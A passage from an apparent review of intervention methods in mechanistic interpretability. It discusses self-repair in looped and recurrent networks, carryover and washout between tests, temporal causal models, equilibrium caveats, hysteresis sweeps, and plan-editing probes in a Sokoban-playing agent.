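- It decays, because each update shrinks the difference between the altered run and the original one.
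- Later computation overwrites it with something new.
- The network rebuilds the original content from information that is still available elsewhere, such as the input, a backup head or an agent's written reasoning.

Suppose a unit holds the value 1 and the network outputs the unit's value at step 10. An experimenter sets the unit to 0 at chosen steps. The table gives the resulting drop in the output for five versions of the unit. The second version keeps half of its value and receives 0.5 at every step, so any disturbance halves with each step.

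| How the unit works | Pulse at step 3 | Window, steps 3–5 | Window, steps 6–8 | Sustained, steps 3–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves any disturbance | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Receives a new 1 at step 6, which replaces the old value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies a 1 from a second store at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no influence on the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

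The pulse can't distinguish the last three versions, although the unit matters in two of them. The sustained intervention identifies the version in which the unit is irrelevant, and moving the window distinguishes overwriting from rebuilding. The boundary between decay and rebuilding is less clear, since the unit that halves its disturbances returns to 1 only because its input continues.

None of these tests shows where rebuilt content comes from. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the suspected source as well, as neuroscientists have done with pairs of brain regions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. After researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity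 did not recover before the end of the waiting period, so the intact hemisphere had probably restored it in the first case. *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions, similarly reports that animals have lasting difficulties after losing two areas that control eye movements, but only temporary ones after losing one of them.

### Changes that persist and changes that fade

*LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) measures how quickly disturbances fade in looped transformers. The models had learned Rule 30, which updates each cell in a row of 64 binary cells from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each pass through the network performs one update. Kavuncu and Hafez rotated the internal state by a tiny angle at a single pass, then let the model run. In the plain model, which carries its old state forward at full weight, the error took 39 passes to halve. It took 6 passes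 when the model kept 90% of the old state at each pass, and 1 pass when it kept half.

A larger rotation eventually flipped some cells. The plain model went back to applying the rule correctly in 7.7% of these damaged runs, compared with 52.2% for the model that kept 90% and 81.8% for the one that kept half. But the recovered models were applying the rule to the wrong row, and under Rule 30 a wrong row never turns back into the true one. Checking only whether the updates looked normal again would have missed this permanent effect.

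Damage can also persist in memory outside the state being corrected. One of the models caches every earlier pass, and correcting its failed state made the run recover more reliably when the experimenters also cleared the cache.

Conversely, an effect can outlast the state that caused it. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to simulate small machines that change state with each symbol they read. The prompt lists the rules, and the model works out the machine's state after symbol 8 at pass 8, after symbol 9 at pass 9, and so on. They copied the hidden vector for symbol 8 at pass 8 from one run into another. In each of ten models, and for all 237 pairs of runs in which the swap should have made a difference, the next 24 answers followed the run that supplied the vector.

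Those answers were correct at the pass that first computed them, but they soon faded. Models trained only on the last answer of each sequence got it right every time at pass 32, where training had stopped, but only 22% of the time at pass 64. The copied vector therefore redirected the whole computation, even though little of the answer at its own position remained by the end. Measuring only what remains at the altered position would badly understate this effect.

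Holding a component at its own earlier value can damage the computation, so it shouldn't serve as a neutral control without a test. Zhou and colleagues also froze each position at its own hidden vector from the pass at which its answer first appeared. Although these models had learned to keep nearly all their answers, accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each position four passes later did no harm. The early vectors already contained the right answers, but later computation couldn't use them until they had gone through a few more updates.

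### Ouro rebuilds content in each loop

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) looks for repair in two looped language models. Ouro-2.6B runs the text through all 48 of its layers four times, and its training loss covered the predictions at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that Wang and Reid ran 16 times, and two closing layers. It mixes the encoded input back in at every pass through the core, and its training loss covered only the final output.

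Ordinary recording tools keep one activation per layer, so in a looped model each loop silently overwrites the previous loop's record. Virtual unrolling solves this by treating every use of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro then has 192 virtual layers, and Huginn has 68.

Wang and Reid read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which averages over many texts to list the words that an activation tends to promote. Over long distances, the same change to an activation has different effects on different prompts, so averaging mostly cancels them out. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for the end of each of Ouro's loops and for several points in Huginn's run.

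One prompt was a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens showed "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first loop, and "Italy" from the second loop onwards. Both the second and third loops contained the concept, but the averaged linear map between them could not carry it across. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to output words, and that the next loop encodes them again. The interventions are more convincing evidence for this than the failure of a linear map, which is only indirect evidence because the network isn't linear.

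In 192 trials, Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept with another of the same kind, such as one country with another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. They made the swap at every token, in the middle layers of the chosen loops. Each of the three category columns is out of 48.

| Loops edited | Answers changed | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
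| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Editing only loop 3 changed 29% of the answers. A fourth category, numbers, never changed under any of the conditions in the table.

The single-loop edits failed for different reasons. When an edit to loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 among the model's predictions by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4 as the network rebuilt the original answer, which returned to first place. An edit to loop 4 could not be undone this way because no loop follows it. The original answer was already in first place by then, and failed edits raised the new one only to about rank 11.

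Wang and Reid say that edits to Ouro must span every remaining loop. Their figures support this for months and animals but hardly for countries, where editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three. Greater total strength doesn't fully explain the advantage of editing more loops, because doubling the strength of the three-loop edit reduced the number of changed answers from 73 to 14.

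### A null result that disappeared

Wang and Reid also removed content without putting anything in its place. They took questions that the models answered correctly, deleted the lens direction for the concept in the question, and counted how many answers stayed correct. They then repeated the test with ten directions, choosing at each layer and token the ten that together best reconstructed the state. "Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last stretch of passes covered by a lens in Huginn.

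| What they removed | Where | Ouro: answers kept, of 42 | Huginn: answers kept, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction | Everywhere tested | 30 | 17 |
| The concept's direction | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| The concept's direction | Last only | 32 | 17 |
| An unrelated word's direction | Everywhere tested | 42 | 28 |
| Ten leading directions | Everywhere tested | 0 | 1 |
| Ten leading directions | Early only | 6 | 27 |
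| Ten leading directions | Last only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random words' directions | Everywhere tested | 37 | 26 |

All 42 answers survived when one direction was removed from Ouro's loop 2, so an experimenter who stopped there could have concluded that the loop was dispensable. Only 6 survived when ten directions were removed. Wang and Reid's explanation is that later loops can restore a single missing direction but not the wider content around it.

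That is plausible, but the wider ablation probably removed much besides the concept in question, because its ten directions were the most prominent ones in each state. The control removed the same number of random directions, but these account for less of a state than directions chosen to reconstruct it. The wider ablation shows that the model depends on something in loop 2, but not how much of the original null result came from later repair and how much from other copies of the concept within loop 2.

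In Huginn the early null result held up, with 27 of 28 answers surviving the removal of ten directions.

### Huginn recomputes content from the input

When Huginn received a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens could read "Tokyo" in its state from the second or third pass until the end. The state might store the answer, as a stable memory would, or the network might keep working it out again from the input, which arrives at every pass.

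Wang and Reid tested this by reducing the input and leaving the state alone. When they cut off the input from the eighth pass onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they instead weakened the input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four of the 16 passes, the next word changed for all eight prompts. An answer stored in the state should have survived these changes. But cutting the input also puts the network in a condition that never occurred in training, which might break it for unrelated reasons.

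Their swap test avoids most of this problem. Partway through a run, they replaced the incoming input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one ranked near first within about four. The configurations came from only three pairs of prompts, but the lack of exceptions is good evidence that Huginn rebuilds its content continuously and retains it for about two passes without the matching input.

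This explains why only late edits work. Swapping concepts in the last stretch of Huginn's passes changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as editing all three stretches that Wang and Reid tested. Editing only the second-to-last stretch changed 5. A sustained edit therefore gains nothing over a well-timed short one in Huginn, but it can nearly double the effect in Ouro. Experimenters can take few null results at face value in either model, since an early edit may fail because the content is irrelevant or because the network restores it.

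The two models differ in how they take in the input, how they were scored in training, and how large their repeated block is, so Wang and Reid don't attribute the difference in repair to any one of these.

### MR-Loop and DR-Loop seldom recover

Receiving the input again at every pass isn't enough for a network to repair what an intervention removed. Liang and colleagues show this with looped transformers that follow chains of relations between entities. Their MR-Loop (matched recurrence) model receives the input at every pass and runs for as many passes as the input has tokens. Their DR-Loop (decoupled recurrence) model receives the input only once, and the number of passes doesn't depend on the input's length. Both were trained on chains of at most 11 relations.

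Liang and colleagues ran MR-Loop without intervention and tracked whether it recovered after its first mistake. On inputs of length 20, 21 of 64 runs went wrong before the last two passes. Two of these later produced a correct intermediate entity, but none stayed correct from then on. On inputs of length 30, all 64 runs went wrong and none made a lasting recovery, although 22 briefly returned to a correct entity.

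DR-Loop didn't recover well from a small disturbance either. In one test, the experimenters gave a single position the state it would normally have reached one pass later, so only the timing was wrong. The model's average probability for the next correct entity, measured at whichever later pass it was highest, fell from 0.777 to 0.040. The effect lasted because nothing downstream corrected it.

State swaps help explain why MR-Loop can't retry a failed step. The model keeps its current entity at a fixed position at the end of the prompt, and each pass applies the next relation to it. When the experimenters replaced the state at that position with one from another example, the model applied the next relation from the original prompt to the other example's entity. At the fourteenth relation, beyond the training range, this happened 95.2% of the time. Each new entity overwrites the previous one,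 so after a mistake the model has no intact copy to go back to.

A relation's state also changes once the model has used the relation. Liang and colleagues call the state "live" at the pass when the relation is due and "consumed" two passes later. Replacing the fourteenth relation's live state with its consumed state cut the rate of correct steps from 93.8% to 9.4%. They then averaged the difference between live and consumed states (live minus consumed) over the fifth to eleventh relations and added it to the fourteenth's consumed state, which restored the rate to 93.8%. Adding a random vector of the same size left the rate at 9.4%.

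The token named the same relation throughout, so its state must also record whether the model has already used that relation. The direction was estimated and tested on the same 64 chains, so the result shows transfer to later positions but not to new chains.

Swapping states between passes confirms that this status controls the computation. When the due relation's state was replaced with its state from a later pass, the model skipped that relation and applied the following one in 54 of 58 cases. When the previous relation's state was replaced with its earlier state, the model applied that relation a second time in 54 of 59 cases.

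DR-Loop has a similar distinction between "fresh" and "aged" entities. Five passes after the model computed an entity, the state still decoded to the right name 96.9% of the time. But when the experimenters inserted this aged state where the model needed an entity for its next step, the correct result had an average probability of 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the fresh state. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states to the aged state raised the probability to 0.698. An experimenter who patches in correct but aged content could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that content.

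MR-Loop probably differs from Huginn because a repair takes it more passes, though this is an inference, since nobody has compared the models directly. Huginn can produce a new answer within about four passes of a new input. MR-Loop needs one pass for each relation, so a mistake at the thirteenth leaves too few passes to start again, and the earlier relations already count as used.

When errors persist, even a low error rate adds up. If each step fails with probability $h$ and the model never recovers, the chance of completing $K$ steps is

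$$S_K = (1-h)^K$$

MR-Loop answered 65.6% of the length-20 inputs correctly, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.2% per step over their 19 relations. At the same rate, it should have solved around half of the 64 inputs with 29 relations. It solved none, so its steps must also become less reliable on longer inputs. In a related test on a separate set of chains, replacing the state at the fixed position in a long run with the matching state from a shorter run raised the rate of correct steps from 5.5% to 83.6%. The entity due at that point was the same in both runs, but the shorter run's state was in a more usable form.

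### Self-repair after ablation

Ordinary transformers also compensate for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on general text. They first calculated a head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word. They then replaced that output with one from unrelated text and measured how far the logit really fell:

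$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes ablating a head raised the correct word's logit.

Some of the repair happens even if no other head or neuron responds to the removal. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

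Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their view, the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already pushing against the ablated component in the intact network. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters varied the signal in these core neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of other parts further on. For most of them it followed a straight line:

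$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A neuron with an own contribution of 1 and $\gamma = -3$ contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the verdict. Without the core's signal, it contributes 1 and supports the verdict. The neuron follows the same rule in both conditions, but an experimenter who compared only these two would see its contribution rise by 3 and might conclude that it had switched on to repair the damage.

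Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, typically to within 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against a mechanism that switches on only after serious damage. The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, and the linear relationship held only for signals within the natural range.

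The account doesn't necessarily conflict with the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. If the neuron's own contribution were 3 instead of 1, it would contribute 0 in the intact model and 3 without the core's signal. It would look dormant in the intact model even though its contribution changes linearly with the core's signal.

### Acute silencing and permanent lesions

An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions of Nif, a small brain region in zebra finches that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is essential for song. When a drug silenced Nif, the birds' songs became badly disordered, like the babbling of young birds. Yet birds with permanent lesions of Nif sang normally when they resumed singing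 two days after the lesion.

Recordings from HVC suggested that the sudden loss of input from Nif had disturbed a circuit that could produce the song without it. The silencing experiment alone would have suggested that Nif holds part of the song. Right after a lesion on one side of the brain, activity in HVC dropped sharply and its pattern during song changed. The song was back to its earlier form by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern by the third. In a computer model of HVC, removing the input from Nif often stopped the sequence of activity partway, and letting the model's neurons adjust their own excitability was enough to restore it.

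Similarly, a drug that silenced part of the motor cortex ruined the timing of rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. But rats with larger, permanent lesions of the same area performed normally when tested five to ten days after the lesion.

Hu and colleagues compare the finches to self-repair in language models because in both cases the measured effect combines what the component does with how the rest of the system responds. The comparison is limited because a finch's neurons can readjust over several days, while a trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment. Ablating a head for an entire run, however long, is therefore more like the acute silencing than the lesion.

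The closest equivalent of a lesion study would be to remove the component and then train the network further. If the behaviour came back, that would not prove the component had been dispensable, since the network might have learned a new way to do the task. Otchy and colleagues could largely rule out such relearning because their animals regained their old songs and movements without practice in between.

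## Does an earlier intervention change the result of a later one?

Studies of components usually require more than one intervention. Scoring every attention head in GPT-2 small, for example, takes 144. If the interventions are run one after another in a system with memory, the first may still be affecting the system when the second begins.

Experimenters can prevent an earlier intervention from affecting a later test with a reset, which restores every history-carrying state to a recorded starting point before each test. They then choose all the interventions for a run in advance and mark them on the unrolled graph. Alternatively, they can keep the system running and apply each intervention to whatever state the previous tests left.

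### Interventions chosen in advance

Suppose an experimenter plans to set $h_2$ to 4 and $h_5$ to 7 in the same run. These are separate variables in the unrolled graph, so the two interventions replace separate equations, and it doesn't matter which one the experimenter writes down first. In their theory paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues state the general rule that hard interventions on different variables commute, meaning that either order produces the same model. When two hard interventions target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one.

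The rule covers only values that don't depend on the run. If the experimenter copies the 7 from a run in which $h_2$ had already been changed, the second intervention depends on the first. Changes computed from the current value can also give different results in different orders. From a state of 1, doubling and then adding 1 gives 3, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 4.

Many edits to hidden states change one part and keep the rest. Geiger and colleagues show that such edits can still behave like hard interventions, as when fixing one digit of a number leaves the other digits free. Edits along perpendicular directions in a hidden state work the same way, but edits along overlapping directions do not. For example, two edits to the state (0, 0) might set the component along (1, 0) to 1 and then set the component along (0.6, 0.8) to 0. This order produces (0.64, −0.48), while the reverse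 order produces (1, 0). Anyone who inserts one concept direction and removes another at the same site should therefore report the order.

Interventions that commute can still affect each other's results. Setting $h_5$ to 7 blocks the later effects of changing $h_2$, but only if $h$ is the only thing that carries history. Suppose the state halves at every step, and the network also copies $h_3$ into a note that it adds to its final output. Raising $h_2$ by 8 raises $h_3$ by 4 and $h_5$ by 1. Overwriting $h_5$ removes the 1 from the state, but the 4 stays in the note. The note could be an attention cache, the context state of a long short-term memory network, a word the model has already written, or a file in an agent's environment.

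### Interventions with dates

Temporal causal models specify when each intervention happens. In *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025), an intervention $Y(n) \leftarrow y$ sets variable $Y$ to $y$ at step $n$. The model computes everything else from the values at the previous step. A plan can change one variable at several steps, but can't give it two values at the same step. A pulse is then one intervention at a single step, and a window from step 4 to step 6 is three interventions, one at each step.

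A finite list of dated interventions can hold a variable at a fixed value for any finite interval, but not forever. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, give the example of a variable whose rule always sets it to 1. Dated interventions could hold it at 0 for a million steps, but it would then return to 1. For a permanent change, they propose "structure interventions", which rewrite the rule from a chosen step onwards. The equivalent in a neural network is editing a weight instead of an activation. The two edits may have the same effect within one finite run, but the weight edit carries over to the next test unless someone restores the original weight.

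These models assume that time comes in discrete steps and that the list of variables includes everything that carries information forward. The 2026 version also allows a run to branch at random. Under its definition, something is a cause only if changing it could have prevented the outcome on every branch. This definition is probably too strict for agents that sample their words, since some unlikely branch will often lead to the same outcome anyway.

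The 2025 paper includes a medical example in which order and spacing both matter. A drug works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. One dose brings the patient halfway to recovery, but a day without the drug undoes this. A second consecutive dose cures the patient permanently, so doses at steps 4 and 5 produce a recovery that begins at step 6.

If the two doses were separate tests with no reset between them, the second would seem to cure the patient by itself. With a reset before each test, neither dose would seem to cure the patient. A single day without the drug between the doses would have separated the tests, but once the patient has recovered, no wait is long enough to separate them. Engineers call a state that stays on like this "latched".

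### Carryover and washout

The influence of an earlier intervention on a measurement meant for a later one is called carryover. Suppose an earlier test raised a network's output by 1, and this change halves at every step. The next intervention has a true effect of 0.2. If it comes $k$ steps later and the experimenter compares the output with the original baseline, the measured effect is

$$0.2 + 0.5^k$$

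After a two-step wait, the measurement is 0.45, more than twice the true effect. After seven steps, it is about 0.21. The wait between tests is called a washout period, and the length needed depends on the system. Here, seven steps reduce the leftover effect of the earlier test to below 0.01, but a unit that keeps nine tenths of its value at each step needs 44.

With a network, an experimenter can also make a copy after the first test and run it without the second intervention. After two steps, that copy's output is still 0.25 above the baseline. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.45 gives the correct 0.2.

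The subtraction works only when the two effects add. Suppose instead that the second intervention opens a gate that releases a stored number, which is normally 0.2, and that the earlier test has added 0.25 to it. The copy with the gate shut outputs 0, and the copy with the gate open outputs 0.45. Subtracting gives 0.45 instead of 0.2, so it doesn't remove the effect of the earlier test.

Judging washout by the output alone is also risky. For example, a Mamba layer's output may look normal while its state is still altered. Comparing every history-carrying state with its recorded value is safer.

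A change that eventually fades can still alter a test made before it has gone. In the tumour model that Steele and colleagues use, a treatment at time 10 sets the tumour's growth back by ten time units, so from then on its volume is what the untreated tumour's was ten units earlier. A second treatment during regrowth would therefore act at an earlier stage of growth than it would have without the first.

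### Designs for systems that nobody can reset

When researchers run a network on their own hardware, a reset is usually better than a washout period because they can restore a saved state exactly. They can't do this for an agent that has already sent an email or changed a live database. Medical researchers can't reset patients either, so their trial designs are useful here.

In a crossover trial, every patient receives both treatments, usually with a washout period between them. Half the patients get treatment A first and the other half get B first. Suppose A has an immediate effect of 1 and B an effect of 0.2, both effects halve at every step, and the washout period is only two steps:

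| Order | Measured effect of A | Measured effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| B, then A | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.025 | 0.325 |

The true difference between the treatments is 0.8, but the averages differ by 0.7. Mixing the orders cancels carryover only if both treatments leave the same amount behind. Here A leaves 0.25 and B leaves 0.05, and the error is half the gap between those amounts, or 0.1. Shuffling the order in which components are tested therefore doesn't replace a long enough washout. The design also assumes that the patient's condition returns after the first treatment, so it doesn't suit treatments that cure the condition.

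A switchback trial is used when there is only one system to test, such as a delivery company's dispatch software. The company switches the whole system between two versions in randomly assigned blocks of time. Analysts often discard data from the start of each block, assuming that carryover from the previous block ends within that stretch. Someone could test a deployed agent this way by disabling a component during randomly chosen hours. They would have to keep notes the agent wrote during those hours out of the hours when the component was active, or the carryover could last for the whole trial.

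Sometimes the later intervention is a response to what happened earlier. A doctor raises the dose because a patient is getting worse, or an operator corrects an agent at step 8 because step 5 went badly. A simple comparison would make the correction look harmful, because the corrected runs were already going badly. Statistical methods for time-varying treatments adjust for the history before each decision. They need a record of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and each option must have been possible under every relevant history. In a version of Steele and colleagues' tumour with two interacting cell types, the record would have to include the past volumes of both types. An experimenter who randomises the step-8 correction doesn't have to account for unrecorded influences on that decision.

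### Settling before or after the intervention

In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) proved that two ways of studying an intervention on a system that settles can give different answers. One is to build a causal model of the settled system and then apply the intervention to that model. The other is to apply the intervention to the changing system and then let it settle.

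His main example is a cylinder of gas under a movable piston with a weight on top. When the piston is at rest, the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the height:

- pressure = weight ÷ area
- height = constant × temperature ÷ pressure

Let the area be 1, the weight 10, and the constant times the temperature 20. The pressure is then 10 and the height is 2. Suppose someone pins the piston at a height of 1. Replacing the height equation in the settled model with "height = 1" leaves the pressure at 10. But the real gas now has half the space, so its pressure rises to 20.

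The settled model is even less accurate for another intervention. A constant upward force greater than the weight drives the piston out of the cylinder, and the system never settles. The model wrongly predicts that a greater force on the bottom of the piston means a higher pressure and therefore a lower piston.

*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) explains that, contrary to a common reading of this result, settling and intervening commute at the level of the equations. The problem arises when someone turns the settled equations into a causal graph and intervenes on the graph. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) gives a rule for avoiding this, which is that an intervention on a variable should replace the settled equation that came from that variable's rate of change.

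The piston stops moving when the forces on it balance, so pinning it should replace the first equation and keep the second. With the height at 1, the second equation gives a pressure of 20, which is correct. The mistake was to replace the gas law because it happened to have "height" on its left side.

Dash also proved that the problem does not arise when the settling variable regulates itself, meaning that its own value enters the equation for its rate of change. The leaky unit does this, since a larger value leaks faster. In his model of a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain, the water pressure and the outflow regulate themselves, but the depth does not. He simulated the bathtub and gave the data to an algorithm that infers causal graphs. As he lengthened the wait before measuring, the algorithm recovered four different graphs. The last graph, which appeared once the depth had settled,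 no longer supported correct predictions about interventions.

Even the correct equations apply only if the system settles after the intervention. The 2013 paper assumes a form of stability that guarantees a single resting state. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows that an intervention can create or eliminate lasting carryover from the system's starting state. In its model of an enzyme reaction, fixing one concentration makes the final level of another depend on where the system started, while fixing a different concentration removes such a dependence.

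*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) reports that, for the random differential equations it studies, the final distribution is the same whether the system settles before or after the intervention. But *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) states that the result of intervening on a settled distribution depends on the process that produced it. Some processes may not settle again.

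Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes Dash's conclusion about models learned from data from settled systems. For some systems, one causal model is right while someone holds a variable fixed, and an incompatible one is right after they let go. Weinberger sees no reason to prefer either, and so doesn't consider the second model inadequate for failing to predict the effects of holding the variable fixed. That is a fair defence of the model as a description, but it doesn't help an experimenter who wants to know what holding a component fixed will do. With a trained network, the experimenter can usually find out by holding the component fixed and running the network.

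### Sweeping a setting up and down

A sweep can reveal carryover even if nobody knows how long it lasts. The experimenter gradually raises a setting and then lowers it without resetting the system. If the system responds differently to the same setting on the way up and on the way down, it shows hysteresis.

That difference may be only a delay. Take a unit that moves halfway towards its target at every step. If the target rises by 0.1 per step, the unit soon settles 0.1 below it, and if the target then falls at the same rate, the unit settles 0.1 above it. The unit's two values at the same target therefore differ by 0.2. A sweep at a tenth of the speed would shrink this gap to 0.02, and holding the target still would close it. By contrast, a latch that switches on above 0.6 and off below 0.4 is off at 0.5 on the way up and on at 0.5 on the way down, however slow the sweep.

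In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) ran such a sweep on a simulated agent. A controller adjusted the gain, which is the strength of a stabilising operation, to keep the agent's uncertainty near a target. The target rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and fell back to 0.15 in a single run of 30,000 steps. Ziegler ran 30 pairs of simulations. The two runs in each pair shared a random seed and differed in whether the controller acted before or after each disturbance.

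At the same target, the gain was generally lower on the way down than on the way up. The two paths formed a loop in this direction in eight of nine combinations of disturbance strength and starting gain, and the loop nearly vanished in the ninth. Acting after the disturbance took more gain on average in all nine combinations, but in the least consistent one it took more in only 63.3% of the pairs.

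Ziegler concludes that the gain required at a given target depends on how the agent got there, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The controller adds a small fraction of the current error to the gain at each step, so the gain may lag behind a moving target much as the halfway unit does. Because all nine combinations used the same sweep, they can't distinguish a lag from lasting memory. Pausing at several targets in both directions would help settle this.

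Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, reports hysteresis in a language-model agent. A program outside the model tracked the agent's mood as three numbers, and inserted them into the prompt as instructions about tone. Each conversation followed a fixed script of 25 turns that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan compared four ways of updating the mood, with five runs of each:

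| Update rule | Hysteresis area | Runs in which the mood recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored mood, no inertia | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Inertia of 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Inertia of 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The areas rise with inertia, but they are weak evidence of hysteresis in the usual sense because nobody swept a setting up and down. The measure stretches the parts of the mood curve before and after its lowest point to the same length, then adds up the differences. The two parts come from different sections of the script, so they can differ without any memory. An agent whose mood simply followed the script from 0 down to −1 and then up to 1 would get a positive area. Subaharan describes the zero in the first row as true "by construction", so it isn't an independent measurement.

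The second row is also hard to interpret. With Subaharan's setting, the update rule discards the old mood and copies the latest estimate, which leaves a one-turn delay and whatever effect the mood has through the prompt. In the last row, only 5% of the gap between the current mood and the latest estimate feeds into the mood's speed at each turn. Subaharan acknowledges that the mood might have recovered in a longer conversation.

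In both studies, the author wrote the memory into the system as an explicit rule. Ziegler's agent contains no trained network, and the mood in Subaharan's system is stored outside the language model's activations. Neither author intervened on a neuron, attention head or layer, so the results don't indicate whether trained components show hysteresis or how long any carryover lasts.

A comparable test on a recurrent network would scale one component's output from zero to twice its normal strength and back during a single run. The input would have to repeat so that it is the same on the way up and on the way down. In separate runs, the experimenter would reset the network before testing each strength. The carryover would be the difference between the swept and reset measurements at the same strength, and pausing the sweep would show whether it fades.

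## Can interventions inside an agent explain what it does over many steps?

Ziegler and Subaharan each wrote their agent's memory by hand. The best-studied agent that acquired its memory in training is a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have located the agent's plan for its upcoming moves, overwritten it with a different one, and watched the agent carry out the new plan.

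### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and it had no simulator of the game to consult. The version that researchers have taken apart computes each move like this:

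1. An encoder converts the current board into a grid of numbers.
2. Three layers, in order, each update an output state and a cell state (another name for the context state of a long short-term memory network). Both states line up with the board, with 32 numbers, or channels, for every square.
3. The network runs step 2 three times per move, and each round is a tick. A layer starts each tick from its own states at the previous tick, and the first layer also receives the last layer's output.
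4. After the third tick, the network reads its move from the last layer's output. The states carry over to the first tick of the next move.

A 100-move level therefore takes 300 recurrent ticks, and the agent receives the current board as input at every tick. Earlier moves can also affect later computation through the board, since a box stays where the agent pushed it.

### Writing a new plan into the state

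Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from activations, to look for a plan in these states. For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

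The probes read the cell state after the third tick and did far better than probes given only the board. A probe given a single square's 32 numbers did almost as well as one also given the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares. The cell state is thus something like a map of the board with arrows on it. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five moves at the start of a level, the arrows became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

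To find out whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues redrew it. Each probe has a direction $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and the edit adds that direction to the cell state $g$ at one square:

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Each test level had a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. The routes were paths for the agent to walk in one type of level and paths for it to push a box along in the other. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type by hand, then expanded each set to 200 by reflection and rotation. The edit wrote "never" on squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

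| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random directions | Box goes the long way | Same edit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well on walking routes, and their results varied widely between random sets (standard deviations of 33 to 38 points). With only two routes available, an edit can succeed just by disrupting the short one, whatever it writes on the other. The box results in layer 3 are the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters.

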